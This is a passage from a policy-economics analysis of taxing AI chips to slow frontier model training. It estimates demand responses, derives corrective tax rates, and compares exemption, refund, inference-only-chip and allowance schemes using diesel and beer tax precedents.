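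At the other extreme, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that a model 10 per cent cheaper than another was used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. That is an elasticity below 0.1, but the study didn't adjust for quality. Estimates for ordinary cloud computing lie in between. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, collect estimates of about 0.5, of 0.63 to 0.94, and of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013.

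A short-run elasticity a little below 1 fits the better evidence for customers as a whole. But their demand for chips may respond less to a chip tax than that figure implies, because the tax raises token prices by a smaller percentage than computing costs. If a 13 per cent rise in computing costs raises Anthropic's prices by 2.4 per cent, customers with an elasticity of 1 would cut their use by only 2.4 per cent. A company that rents chips by the hour to run an open model would face nearly the full 13 per cent increase.

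Customers can also use less computing without giving up AI. Michigan Public describes firms that move simple tasks to cheaper models as their bills grow. Fortune (2026) reports a similar shift in data from the payments company Ramp, with frontier models' share of American companies' AI use falling from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. Token prices were falling at the time, so these companies were switching to cut costs, not because prices had risen. A chip tax would give companies more reason to switch to smaller models, which need fewer chips.

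### How frontier labs respond

Most of the evidence on labs is about their spending as rents rose. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and that Anthropic was expected to double its spending between the first quarter and the second. Even after the 30 per cent rise in GPU-hour prices mentioned earlier, three times the money buys 2.3 times as many hours. But as with rents, the labs' demand was growing for other reasons, and nobody knows how much more they would have bought at the old price.

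A lab's response depends on how it sets its budget. If it already spends all the money it can raise, its elasticity is exactly 1, so when computing costs 13 per cent more, it buys about 12 per cent less. If it wants a fixed amount of computing and can borrow whatever that costs, its elasticity is zero. Its elasticity can also be anywhere in between, depending on how willing investors are to fund the extra expense.

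Investors have so far been willing to fund AI developers' expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for Google chips that Anthropic leases for five years. A 20 per cent tax on that sum would be $6.9 billion, or about $1.4 billion a year before interest. That is about 3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had passed $47 billion by May 2026.

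Labs have also done well against other renters during the shortage. SemiAnalysis says that labs renew contracts to keep their older chips and have begun taking shorter leases that smaller firms used to sign. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply. Labs' share of the world's computing appears to have grown, when it should have shrunk if higher prices mainly discouraged them.

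How labs divide scarce chips between training and customers is less clear. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours to save money, so training gives way to customers during the day. But those customers also had usage limits, and the company did not stop training to remove them. Training at night uses chips that would otherwise be idle, and the tax gives a lab no reason to leave them idle because the owner has already paid it.

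The evidence suggests that a chip tax would reduce ordinary inference by a larger percentage than frontier research, mainly because more than half of all AI computing belongs to users outside the five leading labs, many of whom rent at market prices and have less access to credit. This conclusion is weak because no experiment has changed the price of chips for a lab. Customers of closed frontier models might also cut back less than the labs do, since computing accounts for so little of the price they pay.

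### One rate for two uses

Peter Diamond, one of the two economists behind the theorem against taxing inputs, also worked out how to set a single tax when some buyers cause more harm than others. In *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973), Diamond showed that the best rate is an average of the external costs, weighted by how much each use shrinks when the price rises. For two uses,

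tax = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂) ÷ (r₁ + r₂),

where c is the external cost of one more unit of a use and r is the amount by which that use falls when the price rises slightly. When the price change is the same percentage for both, r is the use's share of purchases multiplied by its elasticity.

If a small tax increase makes a buyer give up a chip, that buyer was only just willing to pay the previous price including tax, so the chip was worth its pre-tax price plus the tax. Giving it up therefore loses value equal to the tax and avoids c of harm. Society gains if c is greater than the tax and loses if it is smaller. At the best rate, the gains and losses on all the chips given up cancel out, and solving for that rate gives the formula. Use that continues despite the increase doesn't affect the best rate, however harmful it is.

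In this worked example, training stands for all frontier research and development. It takes 30 per cent of chips and has an external cost of half the chip's price, an invented figure, while inference takes 70 per cent and has none. If both uses have the same elasticity, the weights are just their shares:

tax = 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 0% = 15%.

If training has an elasticity of 0.5 and inference 1.5, the rate falls by more than half:

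tax = (0.3 × 0.5 × 50%) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.5) = 6.25%.

Training is as dangerous as before, but seven of every eight chips that buyers don't buy because of the tax would have run inference. With elasticities of 0.7 and 1, which roughly fit the evidence above, the best tax rate is about 12 per cent. If the labs did not respond to price at all, the best rate would be zero.

The next table also varies the external effect of inference. An external benefit is one the customer doesn't pay for, such as a discovery that others can use. External harms could include misuse.

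| External effect of inference, as a share of the chip's price | Equal elasticities | Training 0.5, inference 1.5 | Training 1.5, inference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 10% | 8% tax | 2.5% subsidy | 24% tax |
| None | 15% tax | 6% tax | 28% tax |
| Cost of 10% | 22% tax | 15% tax | 33% tax |

The best policy in the table ranges from a small subsidy to a tax of a third, though the danger of training is the same in every cell. Even someone certain about that danger needs to know how each use responds to the tax before choosing a uniform rate. The external effects of inference matter more when inference responds more strongly. Changing them from a benefit of 10 per cent to a cost of 10 per cent raises the best tax by 17.5 percentage points in the middle column, compared with 8.75 in the last.

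These rates assume that chips sell for what they cost to make. In a made-up example where a chip costs $15,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the chipmaker loses $25,000 of profit when a tax prevents a sale. That is more than the $20,000 of external harm assumed for a training chip, so in narrow economic terms the high price already restricts sales enough. This reasoning doesn't apply while factories are full, because a small tax then reduces the chipmaker's profit but not the number of chips sold. Anyone who estimates the harm at several times the chip's price will also still want a tax.

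### The loss from use that never happens

The loss from forgone purchases, shown in the earlier table of tax rates, is what economists call the deadweight loss. Some of the lost purchases were worth almost the whole tax more than the chip's price, and others hardly more than the price itself. On average they were worth about half the tax more, so

deadweight loss ≈ ½ × tax rate × fall in purchases, valued at the price before tax.

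Suppose the country that spends $300 billion a year on chips taxes them at 15 per cent because its government believes that training and inference respond equally to price, when the true elasticities are 0.5 for training and 1.5 for inference. Buyers bear the whole tax.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases before the tax | $90 billion | $210 billion |
| Fall in purchases | $6.8 billion | $47.3 billion |
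| Deadweight loss | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Harm avoided | $3.4 billion | $0 |

The country loses about $0.7 billion overall, because it gives up $4 billion of value to avoid $3.4 billion of harm. At the best rate of 6.25 per cent, it would gain about $0.7 billion. A tax based on the wrong elasticities can therefore do more harm than good, even if the estimate of the danger is right.

A 50 per cent tax on training alone would cut training purchases by a quarter, or $22.5 billion. It would avoid $11.3 billion of harm at a deadweight loss of $5.6 billion, leaving a net gain of $5.6 billion, eight times that of the best uniform tax. If these invented figures were right, the country should spend no more each year on distinguishing training from inference than the difference between the two net gains.

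### What AI use is worth, and to whom

The best-known estimate of generative AI's value to consumers comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. They asked American users how much money they would want in exchange for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year for 82 million users. That figure is for 2024, and both the models and the number of users have grown since. Such answers can also be unreliable, because people may ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

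In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15 per cent, with the largest gains among beginners. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before use fell. SemiAnalysis earns money from the chip market, and its evidence is mostly its own staff's experience.

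A moderate tax would eliminate only the uses of AI that were barely worth their price, and the deadweight loss counts only these. A company that gets $5 of value from each dollar it spends on AI will keep using it when the tax raises the price of the same use to $1.07. It pays the government 7 cents and still gets the $5 of value. The $97 billion in benefits is therefore a poor measure of what a moderate tax would destroy. It would become relevant if the tax were so high that ordinary users gave up AI altogether.

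Most medical use seems likely to continue under the tax. *State of AI* places health among the uses with a low volume and an above-average price per token, and suggests that users pay more because mistakes have serious consequences. Its health category includes people asking about their own symptoms, so the finding is weak evidence about hospitals. The hospital group in the earlier example would pay about $33,000 more for its record summaries if suppliers passed on the whole tax. It would probably keep the summaries and have that much less to spend on care.

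Smaller firms are more exposed to a chip tax. Ostertag claims, without giving an estimate, that higher costs would discourage them most. Rental terms support this claim, because labs lock in prices for years, while smaller companies rent for one to three years or by the hour, so their rents would rise sooner. *State of AI* adds that hobbyists and automated software tasks are very sensitive to cost and move to cheap models. But a small firm that buys tokens instead of renting chips would see a smaller percentage price increase, and it can often use a cheaper model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability, a saving far larger than any tax discussed here.

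Customers in poorer countries could pay an American tax without receiving any of the revenue, because most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. A price increase of a few cents also matters more to a clinic with a small budget. There is little direct evidence on how such customers respond. *State of AI* reports that Asia's share of spending on OpenRouter rose from about 13 to 31 per cent, which shows that demand is spreading. But this figure doesn't isolate poorer countries, since Asia includes Japan and Singapore as well as Bangladesh, and the study located users by their billing details.

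Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on tokens could slow the spread of cheap AI. But they argue that the government could wait to impose it until AI is producing exceptional economic growth, and that unemployment and inequality would do more harm than higher prices. Waiting makes sense for a tax meant to share out the gains, but a tax delayed that long would come too late to slow frontier training, as would one on Korinek and Lockwood's timetable.

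### Whether progress outruns the tax

Another reply to concerns about users is that they would hardly notice the tax for long. According to Epoch AI, AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, about eight months of progress would offset the price increase from a 20 per cent tax. Software improvements can reduce costs faster. OpenAI reports that one round of improvements to its code cut the cost of serving a model by 20 per cent. If a chip tax had raised that cost by 13 per cent at the same time, the cost would still have fallen by 9 per cent.

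Token prices can fall even faster. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's list price by about 80 per cent three weeks after its launch. For a customer paying 7 per cent extra because of a chip tax, that cut would have far outweighed the increase. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a longer decline, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for better models by early 2026.

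Not every user gets these savings. OpenAI did not change the price of Sol, its most powerful model at the time. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price people paid per token stayed fairly steady in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models. Chips can also become more expensive to rent even as newer ones do more work per dollar, as happened in 2026.

Even with progress, the tax still delays users, as it does frontier training. The hospital gets its cheaper summaries some weeks or months later than it would without the tax, and the deadweight loss recurs every year. The delay could be shorter for a lab that can borrow to cover the higher price.

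## Whether exemptions and rebates could single out training

A government could collect a chip tax at the port and still spare ordinary inference. It could exempt chips that buyers declare for inference, refund owners for inference they can prove they ran, leave chips made specially for inference untaxed, or let small owners buy some chips tax-free. Taxes on imports, fuel and beer already use these methods, and the diesel tax provides good evidence of how people cheat.

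### Exempting a declared use

The closest model for an exemption at purchase is the January 2026 duty on advanced chips mentioned earlier, which President Trump imposed in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). The duty is 25 per cent of the chip's value and covers only two narrow ranges of speed and memory bandwidth. The measure of speed multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. For Nvidia's H200, that is

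989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

One range covers chips with processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4.5 and 5 terabytes a second. The H200, at 4.8 terabytes a second, falls within it. The H100 is just as fast, but the duty doesn't apply to it because its memory is slower. The duty also doesn't apply to any chip with performance above 21,100, the top of the other range. Those chips include the GB300s that trained Beam.

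Even chips within the two ranges are exempt for nearly all domestic uses, including data centres and research and development. A data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for "AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". That is enough to power about 67,000 chips, at the earlier assumption of 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The data-centre exemption therefore covers sites big enough for frontier training but not a hospital's server room, which would have to qualify for a different exemption. A tax aimed at frontier risk would need to tax the large sites and exempt the small ones, and it could not exempt research and development.

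Importers claim an exemption by entering a code on the customs form. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* lists the codes but does not require proof. The law firm White & Case notes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the instructions do not explain how importers should support their claims. By contrast, customs requires documents for some imported farm machinery showing how the buyer used it.

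The lack of proof matters less for this duty than it would for a tax on training. White & Case infer that the duty targets H200s and AMD's MI325X chips that enter the United States for a security test and then go on to China. The proclamation accordingly rules out drawback, the usual refund of duty when goods leave the country. Customs officers can tell these chips from others because the exporter needs a licence, but they would have no such document to help them tell training from inference inside an American data centre.

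The government has considered broader rules since January. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) says the Commerce Department was due to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. At about that time, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that the data-centre exemption might end. In September the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the planned duties (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). That relief would depend on who makes the chips, so it would not separate training from inference.

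The exemption was still under review in October, according to CCIA. The group wants the government to keep it and drop the 100-megawatt minimum. In November USTR (2026), the office that runs American trade policy, proposed action against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. The South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (안, 2026) reported that the proposed tariffs exclude semiconductors, which already have their own duty, and IT equipment, whatever its use.

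Importers paid almost none of the duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25 per cent duty on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion. Hsiao attributes the gap to the data-centre exemption, but the narrow ranges of chips the duty covers must explain part of it, since newer and faster chips fell outside those ranges and needed no exemption.

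### Moving chips that a lab already owns

A lab could avoid much of the tax without making a false statement, because it can buy exempt chips for inference and move its older chips to training.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips that it bought before the tax, and uses half for training and half to serve customers. It wants to double both uses. If it bought 50,000 new chips for each, it would owe $8,000 in tax on each new training chip, or $400 million. Instead, it buys 100,000 chips, truthfully declares them all for inference, and uses them to serve all its customers. It then moves the 50,000 chips that used to serve customers to training. The lab now has 100,000 chips for each use and owes no tax.

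In general, the lab pays tax only on

growth in training chips − chips already used for inference,

or on none if the result is negative. The lab does give something up, since it has to train on its older chips, which may be slower or have weaker links. But it would have used those chips for something anyway, so it loses only to the extent that the new chips are better suited to training than to inference.

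The government could charge the tax later if an exempt chip moved to training. It would then have to track each chip for years and know what the chip was computing, which collecting the tax at the port was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule would also not cover chips that a lab bought before the tax began. Cloud companies would make the rule harder to apply, because a company can truthfully say it is buying chips for a customer's chatbot and then rent them to a frontier developer a year later.

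### What a false declaration is worth

A buyer could also simply lie. On 100,000 training chips, a false declaration would save

100,000 × $8,000 = $800 million.

A company that cares only about the average outcome will be honest if what it would pay if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than the tax it would avoid. So the payment must be more than the tax divided by the chance of being caught.

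| Chance of detection | Payment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | over $1.6 billion |
| 10% | over $8 billion |
| 5% | over $16 billion |
| 1% | over $80 billion |

These payments include the unpaid tax, so at a one-in-ten chance the penalty itself would have to exceed $7.2 billion, when the chips cost only $4 billion.

American customs law limits the civil penalty for fraud to the value of the goods, on top of the unpaid duty. For these chips, the company would pay at most $4.8 billion, which is enough to deter fraud only if the chance of detection is above one in six. If the false declaration was merely negligent, the penalty is at most twice the unpaid duty. The company would then pay up to $2.4 billion, and the chance of detection would have to be above one in three. A lab could often argue for the lower penalty by saying it had misunderstood the rules, since generating answers for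 reinforcement learning, for instance, is inference by one definition and training by another.

The calculation leaves out some strong reasons to be honest. Executives can go to prison for fraud, and many employees would know if 100,000 chips declared for inference were training a model. American programmes for reporting large tax and customs frauds typically pay informants 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, which would be at least $120 million here. So the real chance of catching an outright lie on this scale could be well above one in ten. But a company with large debts and little cash may be unable to pay $8 billion, and any part of the penalty it cannot pay would not deter it.

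### Refunding the tax on proof of use

Under a refund, every owner pays the tax first and gets money back for each hour of inference it can prove. In the earlier example, the refund would be about 33 cents an hour. An owner would get back the whole $8,000 for a chip used only to serve customers, and $4,000 for a chip that spent half its life on training.

The United States treats petrol used on farms this way. A farmer who runs a tractor on petrol pays the federal tax of 18.4 cents a gallon at the pump, then claims almost all of it back as a credit on an income-tax return. The farmer has to record how many gallons were used and for what. A farmer might be tempted to claim for petrol used in the family car, but can't plausibly claim for more than the farm's machinery could burn.

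Economists call a tax paired with a refund a deposit-refund system. The familiar case is a deposit on bottles. Catching people who litter is difficult, so the shop charges everyone a deposit and pays it back on the bottles that people return. Litterers lose their deposits without anyone having to catch them. In the same way, a chip tax with refunds can charge for training without measuring any training. If the tax is t per chip-hour and the refund is r, then

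training pays t, and proven inference pays t − r.

The rates on training and inference can therefore match their different external costs. With the invented costs used earlier, 60 cents an hour for training and 5 cents for inference, the tax would be 60 cents an hour and the refund for inference 55 cents. Murty's warning that refunds defeat a corrective tax does not apply here, because owners would get money back only to the extent that inference does less harm than training.

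Refunds also handle the movement of chips between uses better than exemptions do, because they are based on hours of work rather than on the chip itself. The next table assumes that the lab from the earlier example quadruples its fleet every year, as OpenAI did with its computing in 2025. The lab splits its chips evenly between training and inference, reports their use truthfully, and arranges them to pay as little tax as possible. The last two columns show how many of its training chips have borne the tax.

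| | All chips | Training chips | Taxed, with exemption at purchase | Taxed, with refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Year 2 | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Year 3 | 6.4 million | 3.2 million | 2.1 million | 3.1 million |

With refunds, the lab can avoid tax only by training on the 100,000 chips it owned at the start, which soon become a tiny part of the fleet. With the exemption, the lab can move last year's exempt chips to training every year, so about a third of its training chips are never taxed. The exemption would do even worse if the lab grew more slowly, and if the fleet only doubled each year, the lab would never pay any tax.

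Refunds cost honest users money because they have to wait for them. If an owner pays $8,000 upfront, gets back $2,000 at the end of each of four years and discounts future money at 7 per cent, the delay costs about $1,230, or 5 cents per chip-hour. The government could pay interest to make up for this. Otherwise the delay would hurt smaller companies most, because they have less access to credit.

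### Billing records as proof

The obvious evidence for a refund is billing records showing that a customer paid for a model's output. These are harder to fake than a declaration that no training occurred. Nobody can produce a document showing that a chip never trained a model, so a tax office that doubts such a declaration has to find evidence of training on its own. But when an owner claims a refund, missing evidence counts against the owner.

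The customer's accounts should also show the payment on an invoice, and the seller's audited revenue should include the sale. By the earlier figures, Anthropic spent at most 18 per cent of its customers' payments on computing to serve them, so if a chip-hour costs $2.50, it corresponds to at least $14 of sales. A lab with similar prices would have to invent a $14 sale to claim a false refund of 33 cents. If the lab was profitable, it would owe $2.90 in corporate tax on that sale, almost nine times the refund.

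The lab would have to invent about $34 billion of sales over four years to recover the tax on 100,000 training chips. That is more than $8 billion a year, or about a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. Auditors and investors would probably notice. The extra income tax on the invented sales would not deter a lab that was making losses, but lying to investors about revenue on this scale would be a serious crime in itself.

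It would be much easier to exaggerate how many chips the real customers needed, because bills show tokens and dollars, not chip-hours. A lab that served its customers with 40,000 chips could claim it used 60,000 and collect refunds on 20,000 that were training models. The government could avoid this by refunding a fixed percentage of sales, but no single percentage would suit every seller. Anthropic would need about 2.4 per cent to cover the tax on its customers' computing, while a company that hosts open models and spends, say, 70 per cent of its revenue on computing would need about 9 per cent. A better method would be for an auditor to run each model on a few chips, measure how many tokens they produce in an hour, and use that rate to convert the tokens the company sold into chip-hours.

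Some genuine sales should not earn a refund either. If a lab sold tokens to its own subsidiary, the invoice would be real but the money would stay in the group, so the law would have to exclude sales between related companies. Two rival labs could also buy tokens from each other to run their research agents, and both would have valid invoices for work that speeds up frontier development. Labs may be too worried about their secrets to do this on a large scale.

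The bigger problem is ordinary inference that nobody bills for. Free chatbots, the models that choose which posts Meta's users see, and a hospital's model on its own servers all use chips without selling output. By the earlier estimates, frontier research and development uses 30 per cent of AI computing, the five leading labs' customers use 15 per cent, and everyone else uses 55 per cent. If only the five labs' customer inference earned refunds, 35 per cent of the remaining tax would fall on frontier research and development, slightly more than the 30 per cent under a uniform tax. If half of everyone else's computing also qualified, a share assumed here for illustration, the figure would rise to 52 per cent. A refund based on bills is hard to cheat, but it would leave unbilled inference taxed along with training.

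The government could accept other evidence for unbilled uses, such as a hospital's records of the documents it summarised. Each new kind of evidence would spare more harmless users from the tax, but would also bring back some of the chances to cheat that requiring bills removes. The government could reasonably accept weaker evidence from hospitals than from frontier developers, which have far more to gain from mislabelling training as inference.

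### Dyed diesel and untaxed chips

The best evidence on physically marking an untaxed product comes from diesel. The United States taxes diesel for road vehicles but not for heating or farm machinery. Until October 1993, heating oil and road diesel could be the same liquid, and inspectors could tell only from paperwork whether a truck was running on untaxed fuel. The federal government then began requiring red dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution, so an inspector could catch an evader by looking at the fuel in the tank.

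Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26 per cent after the change, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. If all of the extra taxed fuel had previously gone into trucks untaxed, then

0.26 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 21 per cent

of road diesel had been escaping the tax. The increase was greater in states with higher taxes and in those where audits probably cost more. Before the dye, heating-oil sales also responded less to the temperature, which suggests that much of the oil was not heating anyone's home.

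The evasion also reduced the revenue gained from raising the tax rate. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that a 10 per cent increase in the rate raised revenue by 6 per cent before the dye was introduced, but would have raised it by 8.5 per cent without evasion. In an earlier version of the study, they report that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, two undyed substitutes, rose after the change, a sign that evaders adapted.

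Diesel tax relief before the dye shows the risk of exempting declared uses, because it depended largely on buyers' honesty and on audits. The 21 per cent figure can't be applied directly to chips, because many thousands of truckers and fuel dealers had the chance to cheat, whereas a few companies buy most AI chips. Those companies are easier to watch, but each has far more to gain from cheating.

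Dye also makes a modest penalty effective. The federal penalty for using dyed fuel on the road is $10 a gallon or $1,000, whichever is greater. A trucker who fills a 100-gallon tank with dyed fuel saves $24.40 in federal tax and risks a $1,000 penalty, so cheating loses money on average if inspectors check more than one tankful in 41. For 100,000 chips, a penalty in the same proportion to the tax evaded would be about $33 billion.

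For chips, the equivalent would be to exempt inference-only chips. Customs officers could recognise them easily and owners could not switch them to training, but labs could still use them to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

Chipmakers would also have a reason to design products that just met the definition of an inference chip but were as useful for training as the rules allowed. Nvidia responded to export controls in a similar way. This is legal, so no penalty would deter it. Under the January duty, a chip as fast as the H200 but with 5 per cent more memory bandwidth would fall outside the taxed range and be free of duty. The government could revise the definition every year, but buyers would keep the exempt chips they already had.

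A chipmaker could instead sell ordinary chips with software that blocks training. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, with gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within about a year and a half, miners had software that restored the full speed. Much more money would be at stake in a tax on AI chips, so the incentive to break the lock would be stronger. A broken lock might also be invisible to an inspector, unlike dye.

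### A tax-free allowance for small owners

The simplest relief would give every owner a tax-free allowance, such as the first 1,000 chips each year, regardless of how the chips are used. A hospital with 500 chips would pay nothing, while a developer that bought 100,000 would pay tax on 99,000.

The American beer tax works much like this. A brewer that makes no more than 2 million barrels a year pays $3.50 a barrel on the first 60,000 and $16 on the rest. Breweries under common control share one allowance, because otherwise a large brewer could split into small companies and pay the low rate on the first 60,000 barrels from each.

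Developers would face the same temptation with chips, since one that could spread 100,000 chips over 100 companies would save the entire $800 million. A common-control rule would stop it from using subsidiaries, but not from renting. A hundred independent cloud companies could each buy 1,000 chips tax-free and rent them to the same lab. They could even put the chips in one building with fast links between them. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their chips, so a rule based on ownership would treat them as having almost none.

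The rule would also miss many of the small users it was meant to help. A clinic that rents 20 chips from Amazon would get no relief, because Amazon buys far more than 1,000 chips a year and would pass on some of the tax in the rent. Giving the allowance to users instead of owners would fix this in principle, but customs officers cannot know who the users will be. Export officials have a similar difficulty when a foreign data centre buys chips to rent out. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a Commerce Department rule in November increased scrutiny of sales to such data centres.

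A better rule for this purpose would count all the chips on one fast network as a single fleet, whoever owned them. A lab could not split pretraining among small fleets without slowing it down, though it could still use small groups of tax-free chips to generate answers for reinforcement learning.

The January duty measures size differently. Its exemption for startups uses a definition from securities law, which broadly covers companies with less than about $1.2 billion in annual revenue that have not been on the stock market for long. A developer could raise several billion dollars from investors and plan a frontier training run, but still count as a startup because it had little revenue.

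Even if nobody avoided the tax, an allowance would exempt owners based on their size, not on whether they used their chips for training or inference. If a third of the computing outside the five leading labs belonged to owners small enough to pay nothing, the tax would apply to about 82 per cent of AI computing. Frontier research's share of the tax would rise from 30 to 37 per cent. The allowance would still spare small firms the paperwork.

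### Comparing the four kinds of relief

| Relief | How well it singles out training | Cost to run | Who could avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for declared inference | Well at first, less as labs move chips | Low at the port, high if officials track chips later | Labs and the cloud companies that supply them |
| Refund for billed inference | Spares sold output, but taxes free and in-house use | High, with claims and audits every year | Sellers that exaggerate their chip-hours |
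| Untaxed inference-only chips | Fairly well for pretraining, poorly for reinforcement learning | Low, apart from updating the definition | Chipmakers, by legal redesign |
| Allowance for small owners | Hardly at all | Low, unless officials have to trace renters | Labs that rent from many small owners |

A declared-use exemption and a refund both reduce the advantage of collecting the tax from a few importers, because thousands of companies may want relief. Differences in how easily those companies can cheat could also change who bears the tax. In the standard theory, prices don't depend on which firm in a supply chain sends the tax to the government. Muehlegger (2015), in *Does Evasion Break the Law of Tax Incidence?*, uses evidence from state diesel taxes to argue that they do when some firms can evade more easily than others. A cloud company that falsely claimed relief could charge lower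 rents than an honest competitor, and the honest one would lose customers.

Combining refunds with untaxed inference-only chips would cover more ordinary use than either does alone. A company that sells tokens could use general-purpose chips and claim refunds by showing its customer bills. A hospital or social network without such bills could buy inference-only chips and pay no tax. The tax would then fall mainly on general-purpose chips that earned no money from customers, which would target frontier research much more closely than taxing every AI chip. Some harmless users would still pay, including universities that train small models, but a small allowance could relieve most of them.

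The combination would still miss most of the chips in a reinforcement-learning system like Beam's. The government could deny the exemption to any chip on the same network as a training cluster, but it would then have to inspect frontier developers' data centres. Because there are few such developers, this would cost much less than checking every owner of an AI chip.

The value of such a system depends on how dangerous training is. In the earlier example, which used invented costs and elasticities, taxing training alone gained about $4.9 billion a year more than the best uniform tax, so perfect relief for inference would be worth up to that much. If 1,000 companies claimed refunds and each claim cost $1 million in accounting and audits, the total cost would be $1 billion. Refunds would then be worthwhile only if they captured at least about a fifth of the possible gain.
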